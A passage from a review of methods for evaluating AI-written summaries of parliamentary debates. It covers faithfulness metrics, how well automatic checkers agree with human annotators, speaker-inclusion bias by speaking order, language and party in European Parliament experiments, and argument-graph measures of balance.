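Cunningham and colleagues use recall to detect inclusion bias and precision to detect hallucination bias. When a summary omits a speaker, that speaker's reconstruction is empty, and BERTScore software normally reports 0 for both measures. The researchers instead set recall to 0 but precision to 1, because a summary that leaves someone out has attributed nothing false to them. This is reasonable, but a system that ignored a whole party would have perfect precision for its members, so precision means little unless recall is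 reported too. The researchers applied the method to debates in the European Parliament and found that some speakers fared consistently worse than others.

### Checking whether the source supports the summary

Entailment models test more directly than BERTScore whether a source supports a summary. Given two texts, such a model estimates the probability that the second must be true if the first is. Researchers train these models on sentence pairs labelled by people. SummaC, a measure from 2022, scores each summary sentence against each source sentence, and its simplest version keeps the highest score for each summary sentence.

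In a debate, "I support the cap" entails "Lindqvist supports the cap" only if the model's input identifies Lindqvist as the speaker. A developer can solve this by putting the speaker's name before every sentence. A summary sentence such as "Okoro opposes the bill because rural operators would close without compensation" is harder to handle because it combines two of Okoro's sentences, neither of which supports it alone.

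Long sources add a further difficulty, because many of these models can take in only a short text. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, use a common solution. For each summary sentence s, a program finds the K most similar sentences in the source and takes each one with its neighbours, which gives the snippets d₁ to d_K. If M is the measure:

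score(s) = the highest of M(s, d₁), …, M(s, d_K)

The summary's score is the average of its sentences' scores. Mujahid and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite summaries of stories, legal judgments and scientific papers in seven ways that should not affect faithfulness, such as replacing words with synonyms. A good measure would score both versions the same, but the scores of all six measures shifted to some degree. Negation caused particular trouble, as when "three operators will close" becomes "three operators will not stay open". UniEval, a measure built on a question-answering model, failed on such sentences in all three collections. The measures also became less reliable when a claim resembled many parts of the source, as most claims do in a debate about a single bill.

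In measures based on question answering, one model writes questions about the summary, such as "Who said that the pilot ran only in cities?" Another model answers them twice, once from the summary and once from the source, and the score falls if the answers differ. This suits debates quite well, because questions can be about who said what. However, the method checks only what the questions cover, so if they all come from the summary, it can't detect anything the summary left out. It also needs a lot of computing power, as Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) note in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*.

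Claim-by-claim checking splits a summary into its smallest separate statements, and a model checks each one against the source. For example, "Lindqvist supports the cap but doubts the pilot" becomes two claims. *Faithfulness metric fusion* (2025) found that scoring a dialogue summary point by point agreed better with human ratings than scoring it in one go. The human ratings were also made point by point, which may explain part of the advantage.

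The same approach gives clear definitions of precision and recall for political text. In *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025) studied summaries of political opinion articles. Suppose that a source makes K key points, and that a summary contains g of them along with b points that the source doesn't support. Then:

- faithfulness = g ÷ (g + b)
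- coverage = g ÷ K

If the bus debate has seven key points, and a summary conveys four of them and invents a fifth, its faithfulness is 4/5 and its coverage is 4/7. The coverage figure depends on who chose the seven points.

Ri and colleagues used these definitions to test the measures. They assembled 370 summaries from real points, reversed points and points taken from the other political side, so they knew the true score of each. Correlation with true faithfulness was 0.37 for BERTScore's precision, 0.33 for ROUGE's and −0.02, or effectively none, for SummaC. AlignScore, a model trained to compare the information in two texts, reached 0.65.

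The highest correlation, 0.71, came from a language model acting as a judge. A judge receives the source, the summary and a set of instructions, and returns a mark or a verdict. This is the most flexible kind of measure because the instructions can include "check that each position belongs to the right speaker". But in pairs of summaries of the same article, this judge gave the more faithful one the higher mark only 54% of the time, compared with 77% for AlignScore. The judge was Mistral 7B, a small model by current standards.

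Judges also have biases that distort their marks. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) lists sensitivity to the order in which a judge receives texts, a preference for longer answers and a preference for its own writing. A parliament that used the same model to write and grade its summaries would therefore probably get scores that were too high. Cunningham and colleagues kept Qwen3 out of the summary writing for a similar reason.

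Even perfect checking of individual claims would miss errors in how the claims fit together. Zheng and colleagues used a language model to split summaries of television episodes and books into events. An algorithm then shuffled the events, and the model wrote them up in the new order as smooth stories. Each event was true, but the new order implied false causes. The team calculated how often each measure scored a true summary above a shuffled one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. FActScore, which checks claim by claim, did so 50.5% of the time. The best existing measure, GPT-4o mini judging each summary as a whole, did so 64.2% of the time.

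Debates are easy to distort by changing the order of statements. Suppose a summary reads: "Okoro warned that three rural operators would close. Hale said that the pilot had come in under budget." Both statements are faithful, but Hale seems to be brushing off Okoro's warning, when she spoke before him.

### Citation precision and recall

Many assistants that answer questions put links after their statements, and researchers measure these separately:

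- citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ all statements that need support
- citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

Suppose an assistant makes three statements about the bus debate. It links the first to Okoro's speech, which supports it. The second statement has three links, but only the one to Lindqvist's speech supports it. The third has no links. Citation recall is 2/3, because two of the three statements are fully supported by their links. Citation precision is 2/4, because two of the four links support their statements.

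Both figures can overstate faithfulness. A link to the transcript of a whole day's sitting will support almost any true statement about that day, but few readers will search through it. A newspaper article may fully support the assistant's sentence even though the newspaper misquoted the politician. Citation scores measure agreement with whatever the assistant cited, so for political speech they are most useful when the assistant must cite the official record.

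A person or program also has to decide whether each citation supports its statement. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three judge models with two human annotators on about 100 claims each, and found agreement of between 80% and 95%. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied a stricter standard to overstatement. The stricter standard seems right for political speech, where changing "may" to "will" changes what a politician has promised.

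### How well automatic checkers agree with people

The most relevant early test for legislatures is *TofuEval*, by Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024). They took 50 broadcast interviews and 50 city council meetings, each 800 to 1,200 words long, and had five language models write short summaries on particular topics. Professional linguistic annotators labelled nearly 4,000 summary sentences as faithful or not.

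Faithful sentences greatly outnumber unfaithful ones, so a checker that approved everything would be right most of the time. Researchers therefore use balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims caught)

A checker that approves everything would score 50%. When checking summaries of the main topics of council meetings, GPT-4 scored 67.5%, AlignScore, a much smaller model, scored 61.2%, and the open language models scored between 50% and 60%. GPT-4 scored 90.3% on minor topics, probably because the summarisers often padded those summaries with outside information, which is easier to spot. Checkers had more trouble with subtler errors, such as presenting an opinion as fact, attributing an action to the wrong person or changing "could" to "has".

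These checkers are now old, but *TofuEval* has become part of LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines 11 collections of claims with human labels. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) used the benchmark to show that checkers with similar average accuracy can flag different claims. GPT-4 Turbo and a small specialised checker had almost the same balanced accuracy, about 76% and 77%. Yet in 5 of the paper's 14 sets of claims, both checkers flagged fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged. On the interviews, some checkers underestimated the number of errors for every summariser and others overestimated it. GPT-4 Turbo underestimated one summariser's share of faulty summaries by about 30 percentage points. If a parliament used such a checker to estimate its own tool's error rate, the figure it published could be badly wrong.

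Godbole and Jia also found that checkers relied heavily on shared wording. In the summarisation sets, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that closely copied the source. They were also more likely to reject faithful claims that used different words. Summaries of speeches often stay close to the original, so a checker is likely to miss an error such as "every commuter" in place of "the average commuter".

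By November 2026 the leading checkers had improved less than one might expect. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report that their system, which combines the answers of three models, has a balanced accuracy of 79.5% across the 11 collections, level with the best published result. The seven leading systems score 80% to 84% on the council meetings and 72% to 75% on the interviews. Hobbs and Hinson sell GauntletScore, but they have released its verdict on every claim, so others can check the score.

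Their breakdown is more useful than the average. On the council meetings, GauntletScore accepted 88% of the supported claims and caught 73% of the unsupported ones. On the interviews it caught only 58%. Suppose a legislature publishes 1,000 summary sentences, of which 50 are unfaithful, which is close to the error rate that Tang and colleagues found for GPT-3.5 on the main topics of council meetings. At the rates for meetings, the checker would catch about 36 of the 50 and miss 14. It would also flag about 113 faithful sentences, so about three out of four warnings would be false alarms. An editor might find that acceptable, but a service that published summaries automatically would still let the 14 missed errors through.

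Faithfulness is harder to check when the source is long. GauntletScore's balanced accuracy was 81% for sources of under 200 words and 77% for those of 800 words or more. A full parliamentary debate can run to tens of thousands of words, and none of these benchmarks shows how a checker would perform on one.

Using a strong general model does not by itself solve the problem. Do Rosario and Atef, of the company CustomGPT.ai, gave 495 claims from the benchmark to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its balanced accuracy was 73.8%, and it approved 14% of the unsupported claims. Jev, a much cheaper model that returns verdicts without writing text, scored 73.3% but approved 23% of the unsupported claims. The sample is small, and GPT-6 Astra did no measurable reasoning on most of the claims because the test imitated a low-cost everyday set-up, so the result does not show the limit of what such a model can do with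 more reasoning.

The human labels are also less reliable than these percentages suggest. A summary is supposed to count as faithful only if every sentence in it is, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that annotators approve summaries that are mostly right. They had five open language models rate each sentence in four collections of summaries. In two collections, all five models' ratings matched the human verdicts better when averaged than when each summary was judged by its worst sentence. The results were mixed in the other two. The researchers also checked 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that people had passed, and found that 61 were unfaithful. In a further test on *TofuEval*, they found the same tendency within single sentences.

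*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from 84 cases in which GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both disagreed with the published label on a news summary. Two adjudicators sided with the models in 70 of them. The adjudicators were two of the study's authors and could read the models' explanations before deciding, which weakens this evidence. But *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) also found, in an expert audit of 522 customer service cases, that a GPT-4o judge was more accurate than the ordinary annotators on almost every measure.

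Some of the judgments that leading checkers get "wrong", about 20% of the total, are therefore probably human errors. People are still needed, however. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) found that some summaries that people find easy to judge are hard for language models, even where average human and model scores agree. It would be sensible to have a model check every sentence and a person check both its warnings and a random sample of the sentences it passed.

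### Errors that get past the measures

Some errors go undetected because the checker isn't testing for them. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* describes its test as "whether statements are supported by evidence documents". By that test, a checker could reasonably approve "The pilot came in under budget", even though the summary no longer attributes the claim to Hale. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a scheme for classifying errors in dialogue summaries, classifies this error as viewpoint distortion. A checker can look for it only if its developer tells it to require the speaker's name.

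Other errors involve claims that are too vague or too definite. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026), a study of meeting assistants, includes answers that present a tentative discussion as a firm decision and answers that give the wrong reason for someone's position. A model judge could in principle catch both, but word overlap and BERTScore are unlikely to, because changing one word can turn "we might" into "we will".

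Lost context is much harder to detect. A checker given only the best-matching sentence may well approve "Okoro said that he would vote for the bill tomorrow". A checker given the whole speech could detect the missing condition, but a standard sentence-by-sentence test doesn't require it to assess what a reader would conclude. *TofuEval*'s annotators did not label errors that span more than one sentence, so the benchmark can't measure how often checkers miss them.

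Omitted evasions are even harder to detect. A summary that reports Hale's promise to publish the accounts, but not the question she was avoiding, contains no unfaithful sentence. A coverage measure would detect the omission only if whoever listed the key points had included the question and her failure to answer it.

Precision and recall don't measure balance either. When a summary reduces Okoro's and Lindqvist's arguments to "concerns", precision remains perfect and recall falls, but the drop doesn't show whose arguments were left out. Some researchers have started to compare the arguments in a debate with those in its summary, which is closer to what a reader needs.

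Finally, all these measures compare summaries with the record, so they cannot detect errors in the record itself. If Hansard credits a remark to the wrong MP, a faithful summary repeats the mistake and receives a perfect score. The score of a single summary also cannot reveal inclusion bias, which shows up only across many debates.

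## Experiments on which speakers a debate summary represents

When many summaries leave out the same kind of speaker, researchers still need to find out whether the summariser or the source caused the omission. The first experiments to test this used news articles and tweets, and a later one used European Parliament debates.

### Swapping names and counting opinions

*Bias in News Summarization* (Steen and Markert, 2023) introduced the terms inclusion bias and hallucination bias. It defines a summariser as having inclusion bias only if, among people equally prominent in the source, a person's group affects how likely the summary is to mention them.

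The condition about equal prominence matters because sources are themselves lopsided. In one standard collection of news articles, 62% of the gendered words that Steen and Markert counted were male, so a summary that mentions more men may only reflect the article. To show how misleading a plain count can be, they wrote a deliberately sexist program that favoured male words in sports stories and female words in family stories. A measure that expected equal numbers of male and female words scored this program as less biased than a program that picked sentences at random.

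To separate the summariser's bias from the source's, researchers made 20 versions of each of 683 newswire articles, changing names, pronouns and titles so that half the people in every version were men and half were women. Seven models then summarised the articles. The odds that a summary would include a person differed by at most 4% between men and women. But the models also added people without support in the articles, and of those whose gender could be identified, between 81% and 94% were men. Many were politicians from the articles' period, such as Mikhail Gorbachev, who presumably appeared in the models' training data.

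Zhou and Tan (2023), in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, swapped politicians' names in news articles to see how the summaries changed. They took about 158,000 articles that mentioned Donald Trump but not Joe Biden, and about 86,000 that mentioned Biden but not Trump, and replaced each man's name with the other's or with that of Barack Obama or George W. Bush. The three abstractive models they tested tended to name Trump less often than the other presidents in summaries of otherwise identical articles. Most models also linked Biden with the title "vice president", even in articles from 2021, when he was president.

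With so many articles, even a tiny difference is statistically significant, meaning it is unlikely to be due to chance. Swapping a name can also make an article false, since Biden was not president in 2020, and the contradiction may affect a model's output. Zhou and Tan reject the interpretation that the summaries are "anti-Trump".

Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024), in *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation*, studied opinions. They gave nine versions of the models BART, T5 and GPT-2 sets of 20 political tweets with a known mix of left-leaning and right-leaning posts. A classifier then labelled each sentence of the summary as left or right. If t is the left's share of the tweets minus the right's, and s is the same difference in the summary, then:

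bias = (t − s) ÷ 2

A score of 0 means the summary kept the proportions of left- and right-leaning tweets, and a negative score means it leaned further left than the tweets. With an even mix, most models scored close to 0. When three-quarters of the tweets leaned right, all nine models gave the right less than its share. The smaller BART model scored −0.23, so about 52% of its summary leaned right. Further training on tweet summaries often made the lean stronger. After the most thorough training, the same model turned an even mix into summaries that were about 76% left-leaning.

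These models date from around 2019 and are tiny by today's standards. The classifier was about 92% accurate on tweets but may be less reliable on the smoother sentences in summaries. Still, the result gave researchers a reason to look for the same lean in summaries of legislative debates.

### The European Parliament experiment

Cunningham and colleagues sampled 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers from seven party groups. They chose old debates because they wanted every speech in both its original language and an official English translation, and the Parliament stopped translating its transcripts after that term.

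Five models wrote the summaries: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and two small open models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Google's Gemma 3. Each model summarised every debate in four ways from both the English and the multilingual transcript, for a total of 2,000 summaries. As in the doughnut debate, a speaker's score is the similarity between their speech and what the summary attributes to them.

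Two of the four ways were flat. In one, the model received the whole debate with an ordinary request for a summary. In the other, the request added that it must "give equal attention to all speakers in your summary". The remaining two were hierarchical, with one or two levels. Two-level summarisation of the bus debate would go like this:

1. The model reads Okoro's speech alone and fills in a form with a headline, the issue, his position, his arguments, his proposals and two or three quotations. Under "position" it might write that he opposes the bill unless it compensates rural operators. It then fills in a form for Hale and another for Lindqvist.
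2. The model takes the positions from all three forms and summarises them together. It does the same for the issues, the arguments and the proposals, which gives four short summaries.
3. The model combines those four into a summary of the debate.

The one-level version skips the second step. For a debate of 25 speeches, about the average in the sample, flat summarisation requires one request to the model, one-level 26 and two-level 30.

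The researchers then fitted a regression, a formula that predicts a speaker's score from facts about the speech. Let x be the speaker's place in the debate, from about 0 for the first speaker to 1 for the last, and let μ be the expected score. The formula is:

log(μ ÷ (1 − μ)) = (β₀ + γ) + (β₁ + δ)x + (β₂ + θ)x²

The logarithm keeps the predicted score between 0 and 1. The β coefficients describe ordinary flat summarisation, and γ, δ and θ adjust for each of the other methods. A negative β₁ with a positive β₂ produces a U shape, where the score falls after the opening and rises again towards the end. The table gives the main coefficients and the scores they predict for the first, middle and last speakers.

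| Model | β₁ | β₂ | δ, two-level | θ, two-level | Flat: first, middle, last | Two-level: first, middle, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.84 | 0.44 | 1.44 | −1.15 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.41 | 3.31 | 2.64 | −2.01 | 0.46, 0.17, 0.22 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.82 | 2.04 | 2.10 | −1.68 | 0.35, 0.18, 0.20 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | −2.76 | 3.14 | 3.02 | −3.56 | 0.14, 0.08, 0.19 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.13 |
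| Gemma 3 | −1.83 | 2.13 | 1.23 | −1.61 | 0.09, 0.06, 0.11 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.09 |

All the coefficients in the table are statistically significant except GPT-5's β₂. With flat summarisation, Claude Sonnet 4's predicted score drops from 0.46 for the first speaker to 0.17 for one in the middle. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 left out many of the middle speakers completely. GPT-5 was by far the least affected. Its scores declined gently over the debate and didn't clearly recover at the end. The regression doesn't control for summary length, so GPT-5's advantage could come partly from writing longer summaries, which have room for more speakers.

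In the same 50 debates, the Claude models favoured early speakers, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured late ones. The people who open and close a debate often have more to say, but if that explained the pattern, the models should have favoured the same people.

Asking for equal attention did not significantly change the order coefficients for any model, but it lowered GPT-5's scores overall (γ = −0.73) and Phi-4's slightly (γ = −0.22). Cunningham and colleagues don't explain the drop. GPT-5 may have mentioned everyone, but too briefly to convey an argument.

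Two-level summarisation made coverage more even in all five models, but partly by reducing coverage of early speakers. Claude Haiku 4.5's predicted score for the first speaker fell from 0.35 to 0.26, while its score for middle speakers rose only from 0.18 to 0.21. Claude Sonnet 4 did better, because its score for middle speakers, who are far more numerous, rose about as much as its score for the first speaker fell.

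Cunningham and colleagues conclude that hierarchical summarisation consistently fixes the neglect of middle speakers, but their coefficients support this only for the two-level version. The one-level version worked well with GPT-5, did not significantly change the effect of speaking order in the Claude models, and made the small models represent speakers more unevenly. With Phi-4, the predicted score for the last speaker rose from 0.19 to 0.55, while the score for the middle stayed at 0.08. A developer who used the cheaper one-level version with a small model could therefore make the problem worse.

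### Why models neglect the middle

When a language model chooses the next token, it gives every earlier token a weight, called attention, which controls how much that token influences the choice. Each set of weights adds up to 1, so extra weight on the opening speech leaves less for the rest of the debate. According to the research reviewed in *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026), tokens at the start and end of a text receive high weights whatever they mean. The first few tokens act as "attention sinks", which absorb weight even when unimportant.

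*Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) describes a way to measure this effect. Researchers put the same dummy passage at different positions in a text, for example 20, and record how much attention the model gives it at each. Because the passage never changes, any difference must come from its position. They can then subtract that difference from the model's attention to real passages, which gives passages in the middle a fairer share. This requires access to the inside of the model, which a parliament renting one from a company would not normally have.

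Hierarchical summarisation doesn't need such access. When the model fills in Okoro's form, it sees only his speech, so Hale's and Lindqvist's speeches can't draw its attention away. The difficulty returns when the model combines the 25 forms, because some of them are again in the middle of its input. This may be why one level was not enough for the small models. With two levels, the model never has to combine all the complete forms at once.

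The form itself may also matter. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier research in which hierarchical summarisation improved summaries of scientific papers, which have a standard structure, but worsened summaries of every other kind of text. They attribute their better result to headings drawn from political science research on how legislators bargain. They did not compare these headings with arbitrary ones, so the extra steps alone might have produced the improvement.

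Each extra step also gives the model another chance to distort what a speaker said, for example by changing "the average commuter" to "every commuter". The second level is especially risky for attribution, because it gathers all the arguments in one place and the model has to keep the right name with each. The speaker-by-speaker scores should fall if such errors are frequent, but they don't show how many errors each step introduced.

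### Language

The European Parliament's members speak many languages, and models learn from far more text in some than in others. Cunningham and colleagues sorted the languages into four levels by the number of Wikipedia articles in each, as a rough guide to how much training text the models had seen. They found that speakers of languages with fewer articles scored lower. Among speakers in the middle of a debate, the gap was clear in the Claude models but undetectable in Phi-4 and Gemma 3, whose scores for those speakers were close to zero. Speaking order had a larger effect than language throughout.

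The gap remained when the models worked from the official English translations. The researchers had expected it to disappear, because the models then had nothing to translate. It also persisted with hierarchical summarisation, which had no evident benefit for the Claude models here, except for Claude Haiku 4.5 on medium-resource languages.

Their explanation is relay translation. The Parliament's translators often worked through a more common third language, so an Estonian speech might have been translated into German and then from German into English. Any meaning lost in either step would be missing from the English transcript, and a summariser could not restore it.

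The scoring method could also explain the pattern that the researchers found. They always compared the English summary with the speech in its original language. This meant comparing English with English for a British member, but for an Estonian member the software had to match English phrases with Estonian ones that mean the same thing. Such software is usually weaker in languages with little training text. Even a perfect English summary of the Estonian speech could therefore get a lower score, whether or not the model had worked from a translation.

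Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge the limits of multilingual software and the small number of speeches in some languages, but did not measure how much either affected the scores. Scoring each official translation against its original would show how well a full English version can do in each language. Without that check, the experiment is weak evidence that summaries represent these speakers less well.

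### Party

To compare parties, the researchers added the speaker's group to the regression and estimated scores for a speech in the middle of a debate. Left-of-centre groups scored higher with both Claude models. Phi-4 showed the same lean only with hierarchical summarisation, because its flat summaries left out too many speakers for any difference between parties to show. The paper reports these results only as charts with error bars, so the exact size of the gap is hard to determine.

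Splitting the scores into recall and precision showed that left-of-centre members' advantage was mainly in recall, meaning that more of what they said reached the summary. Cunningham and colleagues therefore describe the lean as inclusion bias, with little sign that summaries misrepresented the other groups.

The second half of that conclusion is uncertain, because giving omitted speakers a precision of 1 can hide misrepresentation. Suppose a summary mentions all ten members of one group, with an average precision of 0.6. It mentions only six of another group's ten members and misrepresents those six more, with an average precision of 0.5. The four omitted members each count as 1, so the second group's average is (6 × 0.5 + 4 × 1) ÷ 10 = 0.7, and it appears to be reported more accurately than the first. Calculating precision only for the speakers who appear in the summary would resolve the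 uncertainty.

The cause of the gap in recall is also uncertain. The regression controls for speaking order but not for a speech's length, subject or number of concrete proposals. If left-of-centre members made concrete proposals more often in these 50 debates, a summariser with no political lean might still cover their speeches more fully.

Researchers could test whether a model is reacting to party by swapping the names and party labels in a debate while leaving the speeches unchanged. If the party that was covered better before the swap is still covered better after it, the model would be reacting to the label. If the same speeches are still covered better, the cause would be their content, the model's response to that content, or the scoring. Zhou and Tan's experience suggests using little-known members, because a model's knowledge of a famous one could affect the result.

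### Results from newer models

Newer models have since replaced all five. The debates come from a collection that researchers have used for years to train translation software, so the models' training data may well have included them, and a new debate could be harder to summarise. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested other models for similar biases, though on other kinds of material.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed a document that answered a question among 19 irrelevant ones and varied its position from first to last. In earlier research, GPT-3.5 had lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy when the document was in the middle. GPT-5.2's accuracy in English varied by only 2.1 points across positions, and that of the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, varied by 6.8. Most models still did best when the answer was near the beginning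 or end. The variation could be larger in other languages, and for DeepSeek-V4 it was 2.7 points in English and 6.2 in Arabic. Accuracy varied less for models that reasoned at length before answering.

These results may overstate how well models would summarise a debate, because a model writing a summary has to choose what to include without a question specifying what to look for.

In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) used 40 sets of three news articles on abortion, one supporting abortion rights, one neutral and one opposed. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each set in all six possible orders and was told to write an overview that "fairly represents all sides". The summaries were closest to whichever article came first, by 0.02 to 0.04 on BERTScore. The difference is small, and two other measures showed no significant effect. But the articles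 were the same in every order, so the difference can't come from their content. The European Parliament experiment lacks this control because the researchers left the speeches in their original order.

The newest evidence on summaries comes from *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026), in which models summarised two or four videos at once. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not consistently neglect the middle videos in a set of four. But when given two short videos of household activities, GPT-5.4 covered the first more fully and Gemini the second. Xu and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can show a larger order effect because it captures more detail from the videos it covers well.

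Two other studies found no meaningful effect of order. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) tested 13 open models on groups of political news articles totalling less than 5,000 words. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on up to 300 short opinions from the public. Short texts or self-contained opinions may be easier to cover evenly than a long debate in which speakers answer one another.

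Large models therefore seem to neglect the middle of a debate less than they used to, although the order of speeches can still affect what a summary covers. A parliament that runs a small model on its own computers, to save money or protect data, should still expect speeches in the middle to be neglected. It can test for this cheaply by shuffling the speeches in some past debates and checking whether each speaker's coverage changes with the placement of their speech.

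Political differences persist in the newer work. In Huang, Maab and Yamagishi's study, models under-represented centrist views and over-represented partisan ones. The largest model in each family was not the fairest. When instructed to be fair, models in all three families named fewer of the people and organisations in the sources. This resembles the drop in GPT-5's scores after the request for equal attention.

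*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that summaries represented participants less well if they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans, which matters for speakers like Lindqvist. The gap was up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for tariffs, and about 0.02 for an open question about how AI had changed people's lives. As a check, the researchers compared randomly chosen groups, which differed by no more than 0.002. The scores came from a model trained on people's ratings, which agreed with those ratings only moderately (a correlation of about 0.48), so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size.

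### Whether equal coverage is the right standard

Cunningham and colleagues count a summary as fair if it represents speakers equally accurately, whatever their party, language or place in the debate. The case for this standard is that members have an equal right to speak, and a summariser has no mandate to decide whose speech mattered. It is also easy to check. The case against it is that speeches differ in importance. If one member announces a change of policy and the next repeats an earlier point, a summary that gave both the same space would be a poor guide to the debate.

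Steen and Markert reject equal outcomes for a similar reason. A summariser required to mention every group equally would have to depart from its source, which conflicts with faithfulness. They ask for equal opportunity, meaning that similar content should have the same chance of inclusion whoever it comes from. By this standard, the neglect of middle speakers is a fault, since different models favoured different ends of the same debates. The party gap might be one too, but nobody has yet shown that the parties' speeches were similar in substance.

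Equal coverage can mean equal space for each speech or equal space for each group. *When Bigger Isn't Better* measures both equal shares for left, centre and right and shares in proportion to the source, and finds that models struggle to do well on all its fairness measures at once. If the largest of three groups gives 15 of the 25 speeches in a debate, it gets 60% of the summary when each speech has equal space, but a third when each group does. Equal space for each speech follows the election result more closely, while equal space for each group protects small parties. A legislature should choose between them and publish its choice, because otherwise the balance will depend on the model's habits.

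A reasonable compromise would be to guarantee every speaker a short statement of their position and allocate the remaining space according to substance. In a 500-word summary of 25 speeches, an equal share is 20 words each. Okoro's could read: "Okoro opposed the bill because it would not compensate rural operators, three of which he said would close." That is faithful at 18 words, but it leaves no room for the most important part of his speech, his offer to vote for an amended bill.

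## Experiments on whether a summary keeps the balance of argument

A summary can include every speaker, attribute every statement correctly and still make it look as if everyone agrees on a contested proposal. This account of the bus debate is an example: "Hale said that the cap would save the average commuter £400 a year. Okoro said that he would vote for the bill if it paid rural operators for what they lose. Lindqvist supported the cap." All three sentences are faithful, but a reader who doesn't know that the bill pays rural operators nothing would think nobody opposed it.

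Summaries are probably more likely to lose objections than support. Politicians often endorse an aim before they attack the means, and a bill's supporters tend to repeat the same few benefits while its critics raise different complaints. A summariser that merges similar points will keep the benefits, which many speakers mentioned, but may drop a complaint that only one person made. To find out whether this happens, researchers need to measure the balance of arguments for and against each proposal.

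### A debate as a graph of arguments

Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) built such a measure in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*. Three of the four researchers had also run the European Parliament experiment on speaking order and party. The paper represents a debate as a graph of points joined by arrows. Each point is either a provision of a proposal, meaning a numbered paragraph that members debate before they vote, or an argument from a speech. Each arrow runs from an argument to a provision or another argument, and shows whether the first supports or attacks the second.

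In the bus debate, the provision is the fare cap. Hale supports it by citing a £400 saving. Okoro's two arguments against it are that the bill does not pay rural operators and that three of them will close.

Every provision starts with a strength of 0.5, halfway between rejection at 0 and acceptance at 1. Every argument starts at 0.2, a value that the researchers chose because it gave reasonable results in early trials. Two arguments on the same side, with strengths a and b, combine to:

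a + b − ab

Each further argument therefore adds less than the one before. If v is the starting value, A the combined attack and S the combined support, then:

- strength = v − v × (A − S), when A is at least as large as S
- strength = v + (1 − v) × (S − A), when S is larger

Okoro's two attacks combine to 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.36, against Hale's single support of 0.2. The cap's strength is therefore 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.42, which means slight net opposition. If a summary drops both attacks, the strength rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60, which means net support.

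The same formula applies to arguments about other arguments. Hale's claim that the pilot came in under budget is a second argument for the cap, but Lindqvist's point that the pilot ran only in cities attacks that claim and cuts its strength from 0.2 to 0.16. With both arguments included, the cap's strength is about 0.48. Suppose a summary gives both of Hale's claims but says only that Okoro and Lindqvist "raised concerns". If the program finds no argument in those words, the cap's strength rises to 0.68.

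To evaluate a summary, the researchers build one graph from the transcript and another from the summary. Both graphs contain the same provisions, which makes them comparable even though the summary words its arguments differently. The researchers then use five measures:

1. Argument relevance is the share of arguments that connect to a provision, either directly or through other arguments.
2. The pro-con ratio is the number of arguments in favour of a provision, divided by the number that bear on it either way. An attack on an attack counts in favour.
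3. D-preferability consistency is the share of provisions that keep the same acceptance status. A provision is acceptable if it belongs to a set of arguments that do not attack each other and that together answer every attack from outside.
4. Balance consistency is the share of provisions that stay on the same side of 0.5.
5. ε-accuracy is the share of provisions whose strength changes by no more than a chosen margin, ε, which the researchers set at 0.1.

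### Results from two European Parliament debates

The researchers tested summaries of two debates from 2006 to 2008, written by two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku. The prompt asked for "a comprehensive summary" and gave no instruction about balance. Claude Haiku then built the graphs by labelling one pair of statements at a time according to whether the first supported the second, attacked it or did neither.

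| Measure | Debate 1, Sonnet | Debate 1, Haiku | Debate 2, Sonnet | Debate 2, Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Entailment score | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Average pro-con ratio (0.53 in debate 1, 0.50 in debate 2) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Balance consistency | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| ε-accuracy | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

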